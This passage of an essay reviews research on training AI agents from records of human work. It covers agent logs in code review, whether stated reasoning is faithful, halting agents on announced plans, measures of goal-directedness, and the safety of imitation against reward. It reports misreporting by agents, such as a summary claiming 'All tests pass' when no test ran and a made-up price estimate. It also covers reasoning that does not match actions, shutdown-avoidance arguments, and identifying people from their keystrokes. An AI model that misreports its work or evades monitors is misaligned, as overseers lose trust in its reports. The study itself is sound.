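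Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested whether such a log helps a reviewer find problems. They had three AI models complete 113 programming tasks and kept the log of each attempt. A language model then compared each program with the benchmark's own solution and listed what was wrong, which gave 882 known problems. The same method, applied to 100 human-written pull requests, recovered 81% of the human reviewers' comments.

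An AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, then examined the programs using two review tools, with and without the logs. The table shows the share of known problems it found, averaged over the six combinations of coding model and review tool. The reviewer could see the code in every case.

| What the reviewer had from the log | Problems found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.03% |
| The full log | 25.87% |
| The full log, consulted only after a first look at the code | 27.08% |
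| Notes the reviewer took from the log before reading the code | 27.83% |
| Only what the user and the agent wrote, without commands or their output | 29.03% |
| A list of questions, each linked to events in the log | 30.35% |

The full log helped in only four of the six combinations, and the reviewer retrieved only about 10% of its text. Better presentation raised the gain from 2.83 points to between 4.05 and 7.32. The list of questions helped most with the 51 problems that explained why a program failed its task. The reviewer found 40.4% of these with the list and 22.9% without any log.

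Some of the gain may have come from the user's request, which appeared at the start of the log, rather than from the steps. The reviewer without the log got no separate description of the task, so it had to work out from the code what the program was for. A fair control would have given that reviewer the request alone. Luo and colleagues also didn't measure how many of the reviewer's comments were wrong, so the reviewer with the log may have raised more false alarms too.

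Still, one of their examples shows how a log can help. An agent was adding a feature to a Python library that converts data from one format to another. It wrote that the new code would still apply developers' own conversion rules. This gave the reviewer a specific claim to test, and the test showed that the code ignored those rules.

Luo and colleagues studied agents' logs and did not compare models by their training data. Their study supports keeping logs, but it doesn't show that a model trained on people's steps leaves more useful logs than other agents do.

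People find long logs hard to use. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people supervise a web-browsing agent that listed its steps, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate, which only three participants noticed. A better display can help with some of these difficulties. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about coding agents' logs more accurately and more quickly with a visual display than with the raw text.

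It is harder to tell how often people look at logs in ordinary work. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests by GitHub's coding agent and found that in 58% of them nobody asked the agent for further work. Some of those developers may have read every step and been satisfied, and others may have read nothing.

Many people probably rely on an agent's closing summary, which leaves out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' summaries with the logs of 5,851 coding sessions. Summaries mentioned only about one action in eleven, which isn't surprising because the typical session had 59 actions and the typical summary made four claims. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its summary tended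 to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any of them.

The log exposes this kind of error because the surrounding software, not the agent, writes the log. If it has an entry for a test run, then a test ran. There is no such independent record of the agent's reasons.

### Stopping an agent on its stated plan

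The best case for learning reasons along with actions comes from *Thought Cloning*, a 2023 experiment by Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune in a simulated grid world. One part of the agent writes a thought, such as "open red door to explore", and the other part reads it and chooses an action.

Hu and Clune's training objective has the same form as OpenCUA's, except that it gives thoughts twice the weight of actions. The more important difference is that the thoughts in their training data were the real reasons for the demonstrator's steps. The demonstrator in the grid world was a hand-written program that kept track of its current subgoal, and Hu and Clune translated these subgoals into English by fixed rules.

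Before doing anything other than moving around, the trained agent nearly always announced the action in its thoughts, even in harder worlds than it had trained on. Hu and Clune used these announcements to halt the agent before it took a banned action. In separate tests, they banned touching red items, picking up balls, and picking up the object the agent had been sent to fetch. Halting the agent prevented almost all the banned actions without further training, so the same agent could work under different rules.

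Another test suggests that the agent's thoughts guided its actions and did not merely announce them correctly. When Hu and Clune replaced the agent's thoughts with the demonstrator's, it completed nearly every mission, including ones it usually failed.

The experiment was an easy case, though. Fixed rules produced all the thoughts in the training data, so a simple check could detect a forbidden plan, and nothing in training rewarded the agent for hiding one. Hu and Clune hoped to move on to videos of people thinking aloud as they work, but people don't always know or give their real reasons. They warned that an agent trained on such videos could pick up the human habit of offering "false yet persuasive rationalizations".

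In OpenCUA, Claude wrote the reasons for the person's actions afterwards, so they may not have been the person's own. The trained model's reasoning could still be faithful, because the model writes its thought before it acts and could be guided by it. But the model did almost as well when it skipped the thought, which suggests that much of its success did not depend on what it wrote. FDM-1 produces no reasoning, so an observer can watch its cursor but can't use a stated plan to decide whether to stop it.

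### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four standard tests of faithfulness. The first removes the reasoning, and if the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning. The second inserts a mistake, which should change the answer if the model relies on what it wrote. The third rewords the reasoning, which should leave the answer unchanged. The fourth replaces the reasoning with meaningless filler.

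Another approach is to plant a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues (not the group at Ant Group) in which models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mentioned relying on hints less than 20% of the time. Training to reason may still help somewhat. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training, but the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

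Even when the reasoning as a whole matters, a reader may not be able to tell which parts do. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small language models solve maths problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step to see how often the model reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice checked for an error. The first check had no effect, but the second found a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the correct answer from about 52% to about 94%. The two passages look equally important, and AI judges were poor at identifying the steps that mattered.

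People who check their work are often more reliable, and a model trained on their records will learn to check its work too. But the text of a check doesn't show whether it made any difference, which is a problem for anyone hoping to learn from a model's visible care. Du and colleagues also found that letting a model think at length helped mainly by making it likely to succeed from the first step. The share of solutions like this rose from 24% to 61%, so many of the later steps had little effect on the outcome. Reasoning mattered more often on harder problems.

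An agent's stated reasoning can also fail to match its next action. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, studied three agents that operate phones. They used a model to work out which action each piece of reasoning implied, then compared that action with both the correct one and the one the agent took. The reasoning often implied the correct action, but the agent took a wrong one. It was less common for an agent to take the correct action after reasoning that implied a different one. Larger models had fewer mismatches, but the largest still had many.

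Mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions limit Hu and Clune's method of stopping an agent based on its plan. If an agent reasons that it should press Cancel but then presses Confirm, a monitor that reads only the reasoning will let it continue. The monitor would also need to check the action.

Ordinary process records don't help solve this, because they contain no reasons. Recordings of people thinking aloud would at least contain the reasons people give. But even if those reasons were accurate, a model could learn what programmers tend to say when they write `return 0` and separately learn when they tend to write it, without the first influencing the second. To check for this, researchers would have to change the model's stated reasons and see whether its actions changed, as Hu and Clune did.

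### Whether an expert can predict the next step

Process imitation should most directly improve predictability, because it trains a model to make its next step resemble a person's. A programmer who sees the averaging function fail on an empty list expects a colleague to add a check for that case. If a model has learned to do the same, the programmer can anticipate that step without reading any reasoning, and can treat a surprising step as a warning. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues described checking more closely when an agent took a different path than the participant would have.

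The evidence is mixed on whether models learn people's habits well enough to become more transparent. In the Pencil Code study, the model trained on edit histories reproduced some of the differences in how much students backtracked, so a teacher who knew the students might have found its behaviour familiar. In ScholaWrite, judges found that the models trained on keystrokes had a less human-like writing process than those without that training. Neither study tested whether people could predict what a model would do next.

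The closest research on whether people can follow a model's steps is about written reasoning. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about the timing of events, using four kinds of reasoning: the original output of the model DeepSeek-R1, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and short correct steps generated by an algorithm. They showed each kind to 25 people. DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four, but people found it the hardest to follow. Participants gave it 3.46 out of 5 for being able to follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.84 for the algorithm's steps, which improved the models least.

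DeepSeek had already tried to make this reasoning more human. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), annotators rewrote examples of an earlier model's reasoning in a conversational style, and the company used these examples to produce more first-person training data. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes. The participants didn't see the earlier model's reasoning, so they couldn't compare the two. The rewriting may have helped, but it evidently didn't make the steps easy to follow.

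None of this reasoning was recorded from a person at work, and the participants rated their own ability to anticipate the next step but weren't tested on it. The results show that the most useful training data and the most readable data can differ, but not whether records of people working would be the most useful or the most readable. Records full of false starts might be as tiring to read as DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

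A simple, direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on finished programs and one on the edit histories behind them, and have both work in the same editor. Experienced programmers would read the log of each copy's work up to some point and predict the next step. If they predicted the second copy's steps more accurately, imitating the process would have made the model more predictable. The researchers should repeat the test after outcome-based reinforcement learning, which may make the model work less like a person.

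### When a human-looking process misleads

A familiar process can also make people too trusting. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 12 people an agent's answers with three kinds of summary. When participants accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the process had seemed reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They saw these two summaries on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

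Training on human steps could make a model's mistakes harder for reviewers to catch. If a model has picked up programmers' habit of forgetting to handle an empty list, a reviewer with the same habit will see nothing unusual in the log. The reviewer finds the steps predictable because both overlook the same case. A less familiar process might have prompted the reviewer to look more closely.

Process imitation also weakens logs as evidence of who did the work. A teacher who suspects that a student didn't write an essay may ask for its edit history, on the assumption that typing, pausing and rewriting are hard to fake. How much such a history proves depends on how much likelier it is if the student wrote the essay than if a machine did:

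$$\frac{P(\text{student} \mid \text{history})}{P(\text{machine} \mid \text{history})} = \frac{P(\text{student})}{P(\text{machine})} \times \frac{P(\text{history} \mid \text{student})}{P(\text{history} \mid \text{machine})}.$$

Suppose the teacher initially thinks an essay is equally likely to have been written by the student or by a machine, and 95% of students' essays have a convincing writing history. If only 1% of machine-written essays have one, a convincing history makes it 99% likely that the student wrote the essay. If a model trained on keystroke logs can produce a convincing history for half of machine-written essays, the figure falls to about 66%. These numbers are invented. The ScholaWrite results suggest that imitating a writer convincingly is still difficult, at least for a small model, but a forger could start from the finished essay instead. Schick and colleagues' PEER-Undo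 already works backwards from a finished text to earlier versions that nobody wrote.

Even when everyone knows that a model did the work, its steps may not mean what the same steps would in a person's log. A writer who types "The results show that" and stops for 12 seconds may be deciding what the results show. A model trained on timed keystrokes could reproduce the pause because pauses are common at that point in a sentence. It could also write a guard that returns `None` and then change it to `0` because programmers often make that change, and the edit would look like a second thought. In both cases the log would accurately record what the model did, but the reader would be wrong to infer deliberation from it.

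Steps that produce their own evidence don't have this weakness. If the editor records that the averaging function passed a test on an empty list, the result is equally good evidence whether the model ran the test out of caution or out of habit. For claims about who did the work, the recorder has to note the source of each edit as it happens, as p(doom)'s *crowd code* does, though someone could still retype a model's text by hand.

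## Whether imitating the process makes a model more goal-directed

Behaviour is goal-directed to the degree that a goal is the best predictor of it and that it adapts to reach that goal when circumstances change. For example, a programmer who runs a test out of caution and one who runs it out of habit behave the same way while the test tool works. If the tool breaks, the cautious programmer will check the code some other way, while the other may skip the check, so the cautious programmer's behaviour is more goal-directed.

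Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this in the essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* with two programs that play perfect tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and works out the best move, and the other looks up each position in a table. They play identical games. But if the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first still plays perfectly and the second loses to almost anyone.

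Developers want some goal-directedness, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use. But too much of it worries safety researchers. As Shah notes, an agent that does whatever serves its goal may gather power, or stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it makes sense to attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps predict what the system does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the gain in predictive accuracy from assuming the goal. For one choice among $n$ options, it is

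$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\beta(a \mid s)\right] - \log\frac{1}{n}.$$

Here $s$ is the situation and $a$ is what the system chose. The prediction $p_\beta$ describes someone who pursues the goal with consistency $\beta$ and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. The last term is the accuracy of a random guess.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives that move a probability of 0.8, for an average log probability of −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 gets −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always ran towards the cheese would get the maximum score of 0.69, and so would one that always ran away, because the cheese's position predicts its moves just as well.

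The score depends on which outcomes researchers consider. Any system with fixed behaviour is perfectly goal-directed towards taking exactly the actions it takes, so the goal has to concern something other than those actions, such as the cheese. Researchers also can't compute MEG from recordings alone, because they must be able to try other behaviour in the same environment. The score covers only the situations they tested, and a goal that predicts behaviour well in those may predict it badly elsewhere.

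A system can also miss a goal because it lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate skill from effort with the ratio

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0},$$

where $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_c$ is what the model would achieve by making full use of its capabilities. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives slightly different readings each time. Suppose random choices give an average of 15 cm, careful measuring would give 18 cm, and the model's towers average 17 cm. Its score is then 2/3. To estimate $R_c$, the researchers tested each skill separately, for example by asking the model only to measure a block.

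They tested eight models in spring 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. These models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the scores.

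The ratio covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model that had learned from people to finish quickly would score low on careful measuring, even if it pursued speed consistently.

Looking inside the model can help explain such failures. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids. When a locked door blocked the path, the model always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. This looks like a habit from text about games in which keys are worth taking, though the study didn't test that explanation. Probes of the model's internal numbers recovered a rough map of the grid, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. Behaviour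 alone wouldn't show whether a wrong move came from a wrong map or from ignoring a correct one.

### From predicting a goal to pursuing it

The argument that process imitation makes a model more goal-directed has three premises:

1. People at work pursue goals.
2. Predicting their next step requires inferring the goal.
3. A model that infers a goal will act to achieve it.

The people in recordings are pursuing goals, but only loosely. Filan (2020), introducing a podcast interview with Shah about inferring goals from behaviour, points out that people don't pursue their goals optimally, and that nobody knows exactly how they fall short. A detour in a recording could be a mistake, a habit or a step towards some other goal, and behaviour cloning copies it in every case.

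The second premise holds for some steps, such as what a programmer does after highlighting two lines. But a model can predict many steps from just the previous step, as Shah's table does. Ant Group's edit-prediction model did best with only the last one to three edits, which are too few to show much of a plan.

Models can, however, infer facts about people that aren't labelled in the training data. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) trained a small language model on 10,000 artificial articles by three types of author. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both. The articles didn't identify their authors, but a probe of the model's internal state halfway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. Setting the model's initial state to the average for A-type articles made it write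 A-type statements 89% of the time. So the model had inferred the author's type, and that inference affected what it wrote.

Andreas also reviews an experiment that bears more directly on goals, which are different from beliefs. With an ordinary prompt, language models truthfully answered about 38% of a set of misleading questions. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

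These results support the second premise, but they also weaken the case for process imitation in particular, because the models learned from finished text. People write finished text for reasons too, so output imitation also gives a model practice at inferring goals. Process imitation can add something only if the record reveals goals that aren't clear from the finished work, as it sometimes does. For example, if an engineer times a program after every change, a reader can tell from the log that the aim was speed, but the final code may just look complicated.

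The third premise is the weakest. Andreas argues that a language model as a whole is not an agent with goals of its own, because it can write as an A-type author in one article and a B-type author in the next. A model trained on many people's work could likewise persist for hours in one session and give up early in another, as different people do. This matters less within a single session, because if the context points to a person who is determined to fix a bug, a good imitator will keep trying to fix it.

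An imitator may even have to plan, because predicting what a determined person would do in a situation that no recording covers requires working out what would serve that person's goal. An imitator that can do this is goal-directed in the sense defined here, at least for that session, while one that can't will fail when circumstances change, as the table does.

### Two clerks with identical recordings

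Even a model that plans might not plan for the right goal. Suppose two clerks answer requests from a phone company's customers. One wants to solve the customers' problems, and the other wants to close 40 requests a day to earn a bonus. During the recorded week, every request is simple and the fastest way to close it is to solve the customer's problem, so the two recordings are identical.

If two copies of a model train in exactly the same way, one on each recording, they will end up identical too. Nothing in either copy can reflect the difference between the clerks. In terms of probability,

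$$\frac{P(\text{service} \mid \text{recording})}{P(\text{quota} \mid \text{recording})} = \frac{P(\text{service})}{P(\text{quota})} \times 1,$$

because both goals make the recording equally likely. Whatever the model assumes about the clerk's motive comes from elsewhere, such as text about customer service in its earlier training. It may also have learned no goal at all, only a routine. The three possibilities come apart in situations that the recordings don't contain.

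| Situation | Service | Quota | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | Solves it | Solves it | Solves it |
| Problem that takes an hour | Spends the hour | Sends a standard reply and closes it | Applies the usual fix, which doesn't work |
| Customer has already solved the problem | Closes the request | Closes the request | Applies the usual fix anyway |
| Forty requests closed by 3 p.m. | Carries on | Slows down | Carries on |

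So the two copies of the model never differ, even though the clerks do as soon as a hard request arrives. A MEG score for the recorded week would not separate the two goals either, because both predict the same actions. Arghal and colleagues note that an observer who can design the situations an agent faces can in principle identify its goal, but only under strong assumptions that language models are unlikely to meet.

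A few hard requests in the training data would help. If the first clerk spends the hour 90% of the time and the second 20%, seeing the clerk spend it once multiplies the odds in favour of service by 4.5. But hard requests add little to the training loss. If one request in a thousand is hard, a model that assigns equal probability to both responses has a loss of only 0.69 nats on that request, or about 0.0007 averaged over all requests. The model could reduce its loss more by predicting ordinary typing slightly better.

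A more detailed record may contain other signs of the motive. If the second clerk keeps checking how many requests are left, a screen recording will show it, but the finished replies won't. This is the best case for learning goals from process records. But the model might only learn to check the number, without learning why the clerk checked it.

### Is imitation safer than reward?

Some researchers hope that imitation will keep AI systems less goal-directed than outcome-based reinforcement learning would. A model rewarded for each request it closes may find ways of closing them that no clerk would consider. A model trained to imitate a clerk is supposed to do only what the clerk would do. As it becomes more capable, it should imitate the clerk more accurately rather than get better at closing requests.

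Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, argues that even a superintelligent system need not pursue a goal, but that economic pressure will probably lead people to build systems that do. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes part of this. Coherence arguments hold that others can exploit an agent whose preferences are inconsistent, and Grace thinks they show that AI systems are pushed towards pursuing goals.

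In the comments on the 2019 essay, Shah puts imitation in an unclear middle category, because the goal behind the behaviour belongs to someone else. An imitator that keeps learning from a person will follow changes in that person's goal, but one trained once on old recordings may carry on with the old goal.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the strongest claim for safety in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let humanity die out if they did. An AI system that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, which an advanced imitator should not be.

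Krueger argues in the 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a model that imitates human decisions well has probably learned an inexact version of human planning. People plan over limited periods and want limited amounts of things, and the model might learn to plan without these limits. Krueger is unsure how much this matters, since small errors in imitation may be harmless.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a model clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from unlimited planning. The training data is full of people who plan with moderate effort and then stop, so a model that planned without limits would predict them badly. They also note that working out a plan to predict what someone will do is different from carrying it out.

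This argument seems right for situations like those in the data. It is less convincing for situations no person has been in, such as having vastly more power than anyone has had, because no recording shows what people would do in them. The argument also concerns only extinction, so an imitator that defrauded customers the way some clerks do would pass Cohen and Hutter's test.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator designed for cases where the data isn't enough to determine what the person would do. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator requests a choice from the person with the remaining probability.

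Suppose the imitator considers both clerks plausible and a hard request arrives. Under the service model, the clerk spends the hour with probability 0.9 and sends the standard reply with probability 0.1. Under the quota model, those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator then spends the hour with probability 0.2, sends the reply with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.7. On simple requests the models agree, so the imitator rarely asks.

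Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the imitator's questions to the person become rare over time, and that an event that is extremely unlikely when the person acts stays unlikely when the imitator acts. In their simulation of a travel agent with three fussy clients, the imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs, it queried the agent on an average of 487 of some 12,000 requests, and no client left.

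The guarantee holds only if the models the imitator considers include the true description of the person, an assumption the researchers admit is often unrealistic. The bound is also loose, so it is informative only for very unlikely events. The guarantee doesn't cover agents such as OpenCUA and FDM-1, because they learn by ordinary cloning, which has no such step for asking.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, considered the appeal of a "copycat" that does only what its user would do, but rejected the idea in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. His example is a robot that is slower than the person it imitates. The person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does.

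By many natural standards, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, even though the person would want it to stack slowly. KL divergence is a common measure of the difference between two patterns of behaviour. Under this measure, a robot that always fails is at a distance of $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$ from the person, who fails 5% of the time. A robot that sometimes stacks slowly is infinitely far away, because the person never stacks slowly.

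This objection applies directly to process records. An agent has different strengths from a person, so it can often copy the steps that didn't work but not the ones that did. The fine-tuned ScholaWrite models may be an example, since they reproduced the students' frequent switching between activities but wrote worse text.

Christiano's fallback is to maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well the robot does what the person intended. That brings back the risks of pursuing a goal. Developers already combine imitation with this kind of maximising, often with a penalty, like the one in Minecraft, for straying too far from what the model learned by imitation.

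Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examined the same kind of penalty as a safety measure and found it unreliable. In an unfamiliar situation, a cautious predictor gives some probability to many actions, including bad ones. If it gives 1% to marking every open request as solved, an agent that chooses this action receives a one-time penalty of about 4.6. The reward for closing all those requests could easily be larger. As a remedy, the paper returns to the imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

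### Human motives in the record

Even a perfect imitator is only as safe as the people it imitates. Clerks sometimes mark a request as solved when it isn't, blame a colleague's department, or leave difficult customers for the next shift. Programmers sometimes delete a failing test instead of fixing the code. In the comments on Shah's 2019 essay, Wei Dai objected that the alternatives to goal-directed AI tend to inherit human problems, including untrustworthiness and vulnerability to manipulation. Shah replied that a goal-directed system also has to get its goal from people, so it doesn't obviously avoid these problems.

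Process records may teach these habits more thoroughly than finished work does. When a clerk neglects a request, the finished record contains only the word "solved", while the process record shows the clerk opening a long complaint, reading it, and marking it as solved without trying anything. A model trained on such process records could learn both when and how people cut corners.

Common filters would not reliably remove these examples. Keeping only successful work doesn't help if the check for success is the clerk's own label. OpenCUA's step-by-step check could miss them too, because a false label can look like an ordinary final step.

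Still, cloning limits how common the behaviour becomes. If clerks falsely close 2% of requests, a faithful clone will falsely close about 2%. That is a serious problem, since it means 20,000 false closures per million requests. But rewarding a model for every request marked as solved gives it a reason to falsely close any request that nobody checks. The defenders of imitation therefore have the better argument here, as long as no later training rewards marking requests as solved.

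### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether models trained on people's steps are more goal-directed than models trained on the same people's finished work. Everitt and colleagues tested existing models, Arghal and colleagues studied a single model, and MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure on simple policies in a small grid. Studies of process records have measured other things, such as goal backtracking in the Pencil Code experiment, which doesn't show whether a model would find another way to reach a goal if the usual one failed.

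The Minecraft results suggest that the model learns skills from imitation and gets its goal from reward, but they come from a single game, and no copy of the model was trained on finished work for comparison.

A direct test could use a simulated help desk. Researchers would hire clerks and randomly pay half of them a fixed wage for solving problems and the other half for each request they closed. They would then train copies of one model on different data from the same requests:

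- **Output:** the request and the final reply
- **Process:** the full recording of the clerk's work
- **Synthetic process:** steps that a program generates from the final reply

Each copy would train on the same number of tokens and get the same brief practice with the help desk software, since a model trained only on replies wouldn't be able to use it. None would receive a reward for results.

The researchers would then change the circumstances, for example by moving the refund form, making the usual fix fail, or removing the reason for a familiar step, as Arghal and colleagues did with the door. They could also cancel a request halfway through to see whether the model stops. Testing the necessary skills separately, as Everitt and colleagues did, would show whether the model failed because it lacked those skills or because it didn't use them.

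If the copy trained on the process found new routes more often than the other two copies, after allowing for differences in skill, imitating the process would have made it more goal-directed. If it completed more ordinary requests but kept performing the useless step, it would only have learned better habits. Repeating the tests after outcome-based reinforcement learning, which most agents go through, would show whether any difference remains.

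The researchers should also vary how often the training data includes requests that give the two groups of clerks reason to act differently, perhaps from none to one in ten. If the data includes no such requests, copies trained on the two groups should respond to hard requests in much the same way. If they don't, the recordings must contain some other trace of what the clerks were trying to do.

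## What a work recording reveals about the people in it

Recordings of work capture much more than what someone was trying to do. Suppose the programmer tests the averaging function on a client's payroll, pasting the data into the file and deleting it a minute later. The programmer then logs in to a server, and a colleague's message about a hospital appointment pops up on the screen. All of this is in the recording, and none of it is in the four finished lines of code.

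| Event | Keystroke log | Screen recording |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting and deleting the payroll | The payroll, if the log includes pasted text | The payroll |
| Typing a password | The password | Usually only dots |
| A colleague's message | Nothing, unless the programmer replies | The message and the colleague's name |
| Ten minutes without typing | The length of the pause | The pause and whatever was on the screen |

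Deleted text can make up most of a work recording. *Review of CSEDM Data and Introduction of Two Public CS1 Keystroke Datasets* (Edwards, Hart and Shrestha, 2023) describes preparing logs from two introductory programming courses for publication. Students eventually deleted 58% of the characters they entered. The deleted text included a Zoom invitation whose link still worked when the researchers found it. They point out that deleting something gives a false sense of security when a log keeps a copy.

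Keystroke timing reveals information that isn't in the typed text. The same review cites studies that inferred stress from how programmers typed and boredom from how essay writers did. Even the typical time between keystrokes helped indicate boredom.

### Recognising people by how they type

Typing rhythm can also show who was at the keyboard. Peltola, Kangas and colleagues, in *Identification Based on Typing Patterns Between Programming and Free Text*, studied 113 students in a programming course. They measured how long each student took on average to get from one key to the next, such as from "i" to "n", for the 25 most common pairs of keys. This gives each student a profile of 25 numbers. The distance between two profiles $u$ and $v$ is

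$$d(u,v) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{25}(u_i - v_i)^2}.$$

To identify an unnamed sample, the researchers looked for the closest profile among those from the first 12 weeks of coursework.

| Sample | Closest profile was the right student | Right student among the closest five |
|---|---|---|
| Last two weeks of coursework | 96% | 100% |
| Programming exam | 73% | 92% |
| Essay questions in the exam | 50% | 83% |

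A random guess would be right less than 1% of the time. Students took the exam in a university computer lab, so unfamiliar keyboards and stress may explain part of the drop. The essays were also in Finnish, which uses different key pairs from program code.

It is easier to check whether a known person is still typing. *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018) tested a system for this on 736 people. Its average error rate was about 1.1%, and it made no errors for 21.74% of the people. It detected 92.25% of impostors within 385 keystrokes, or roughly 70 words.

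These methods work much better in a small group than in a large one. *Your fingers are snitching on you*, a blog post about typing research, mentions a system tested on 168,000 people with an equal error rate of 2.2%. This means the system can be set to wrongly accept 2.2% of other people and wrongly reject the right person equally often. At that setting, comparing an unnamed log with all 168,000 profiles would produce about 3,700 false matches, while comparing it with 50 employees would produce about one. Identifying someone also requires another sample of their typing with their name attached, which an employer is more likely to have than a stranger is.

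Finished work can identify people too. Schneier on Security's *De-Anonymizing Users from their Coding Styles* quotes researchers who matched compiled programs to their programmers with 96% accuracy among 20 people and 52% among 600. Publishing only finished work reduces what others can learn about a person, but it doesn't guarantee anonymity.

One remedy is to change the timings. Leinonen, Ihantola and Hellas (2017), in *Preventing keystroke based identification in open data sets*, altered students' logs until typing rhythm could no longer be used to identify the students accurately. They could still infer how much programming experience the students had, so the data kept some of its value for research. But a person might not want to reveal their experience either.

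Removing the timings would protect people better, but how much less useful the data becomes depends on its purpose. *Privacy versus Information in Keystroke Latency Data* warns that removing all keystroke data could make it impossible to repeat earlier studies. A model that learns to edit code may be little affected, since it can learn the order of edits without knowing how many milliseconds separated them. However, a video at 30 frames per second shows when each letter appears to within about 33 milliseconds, so someone could probably recover much of the typing rhythm from it even after a developer had deleted the times from the key log.

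### Building a profile from the screen

A general-purpose model can turn screen activity into a written description of a person. Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that does this in four steps:

1. When the person types or clicks, the system takes a screenshot, and a vision-language model describes the content and the person's actions.
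2. A filter tries to block anything the person wouldn't expect the system to record.
3. A language model writes statements about the person and gives each one a confidence score.
4. The system finds related earlier statements and revises them.

In a test with 18 people, the system read each person's last 200 emails. Participants judged 76% of its statements about them accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence score. Five other people then let the system watch their screens for five days, and they judged 79% of its statements accurate. Many of the statements were obvious, such as where someone worked. But one participant confirmed a statement that they were unhappy at work, and another confirmed that they might be under stress from unread emails.

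These groups are small, and the five people in the second test knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance. An inaccurate profile can also do harm. In the email test, the system treated a phishing email, with fairly high confidence, as evidence of one participant's interests.

Storing this much data is cheap. The forum post *Screencasts could be scalable data + evals for single-user emulation (Guardian Angels)* describes its author's project of recording their own screen, webcam and inputs to train a model to predict their choices, such as which posts they will click on. The author expects a year of recordings to cost less than $150 to store. Here the person recorded also controls the recording, but an employer could store the same data just as cheaply.

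A model can also learn a profile of someone without writing it down. In the Pencil Code study, student embeddings learned from edit histories predicted students' habits better than those learned from final programs. The model learned these habits because they helped it predict the next version of a program, although Ross and colleagues didn't train it to describe them.

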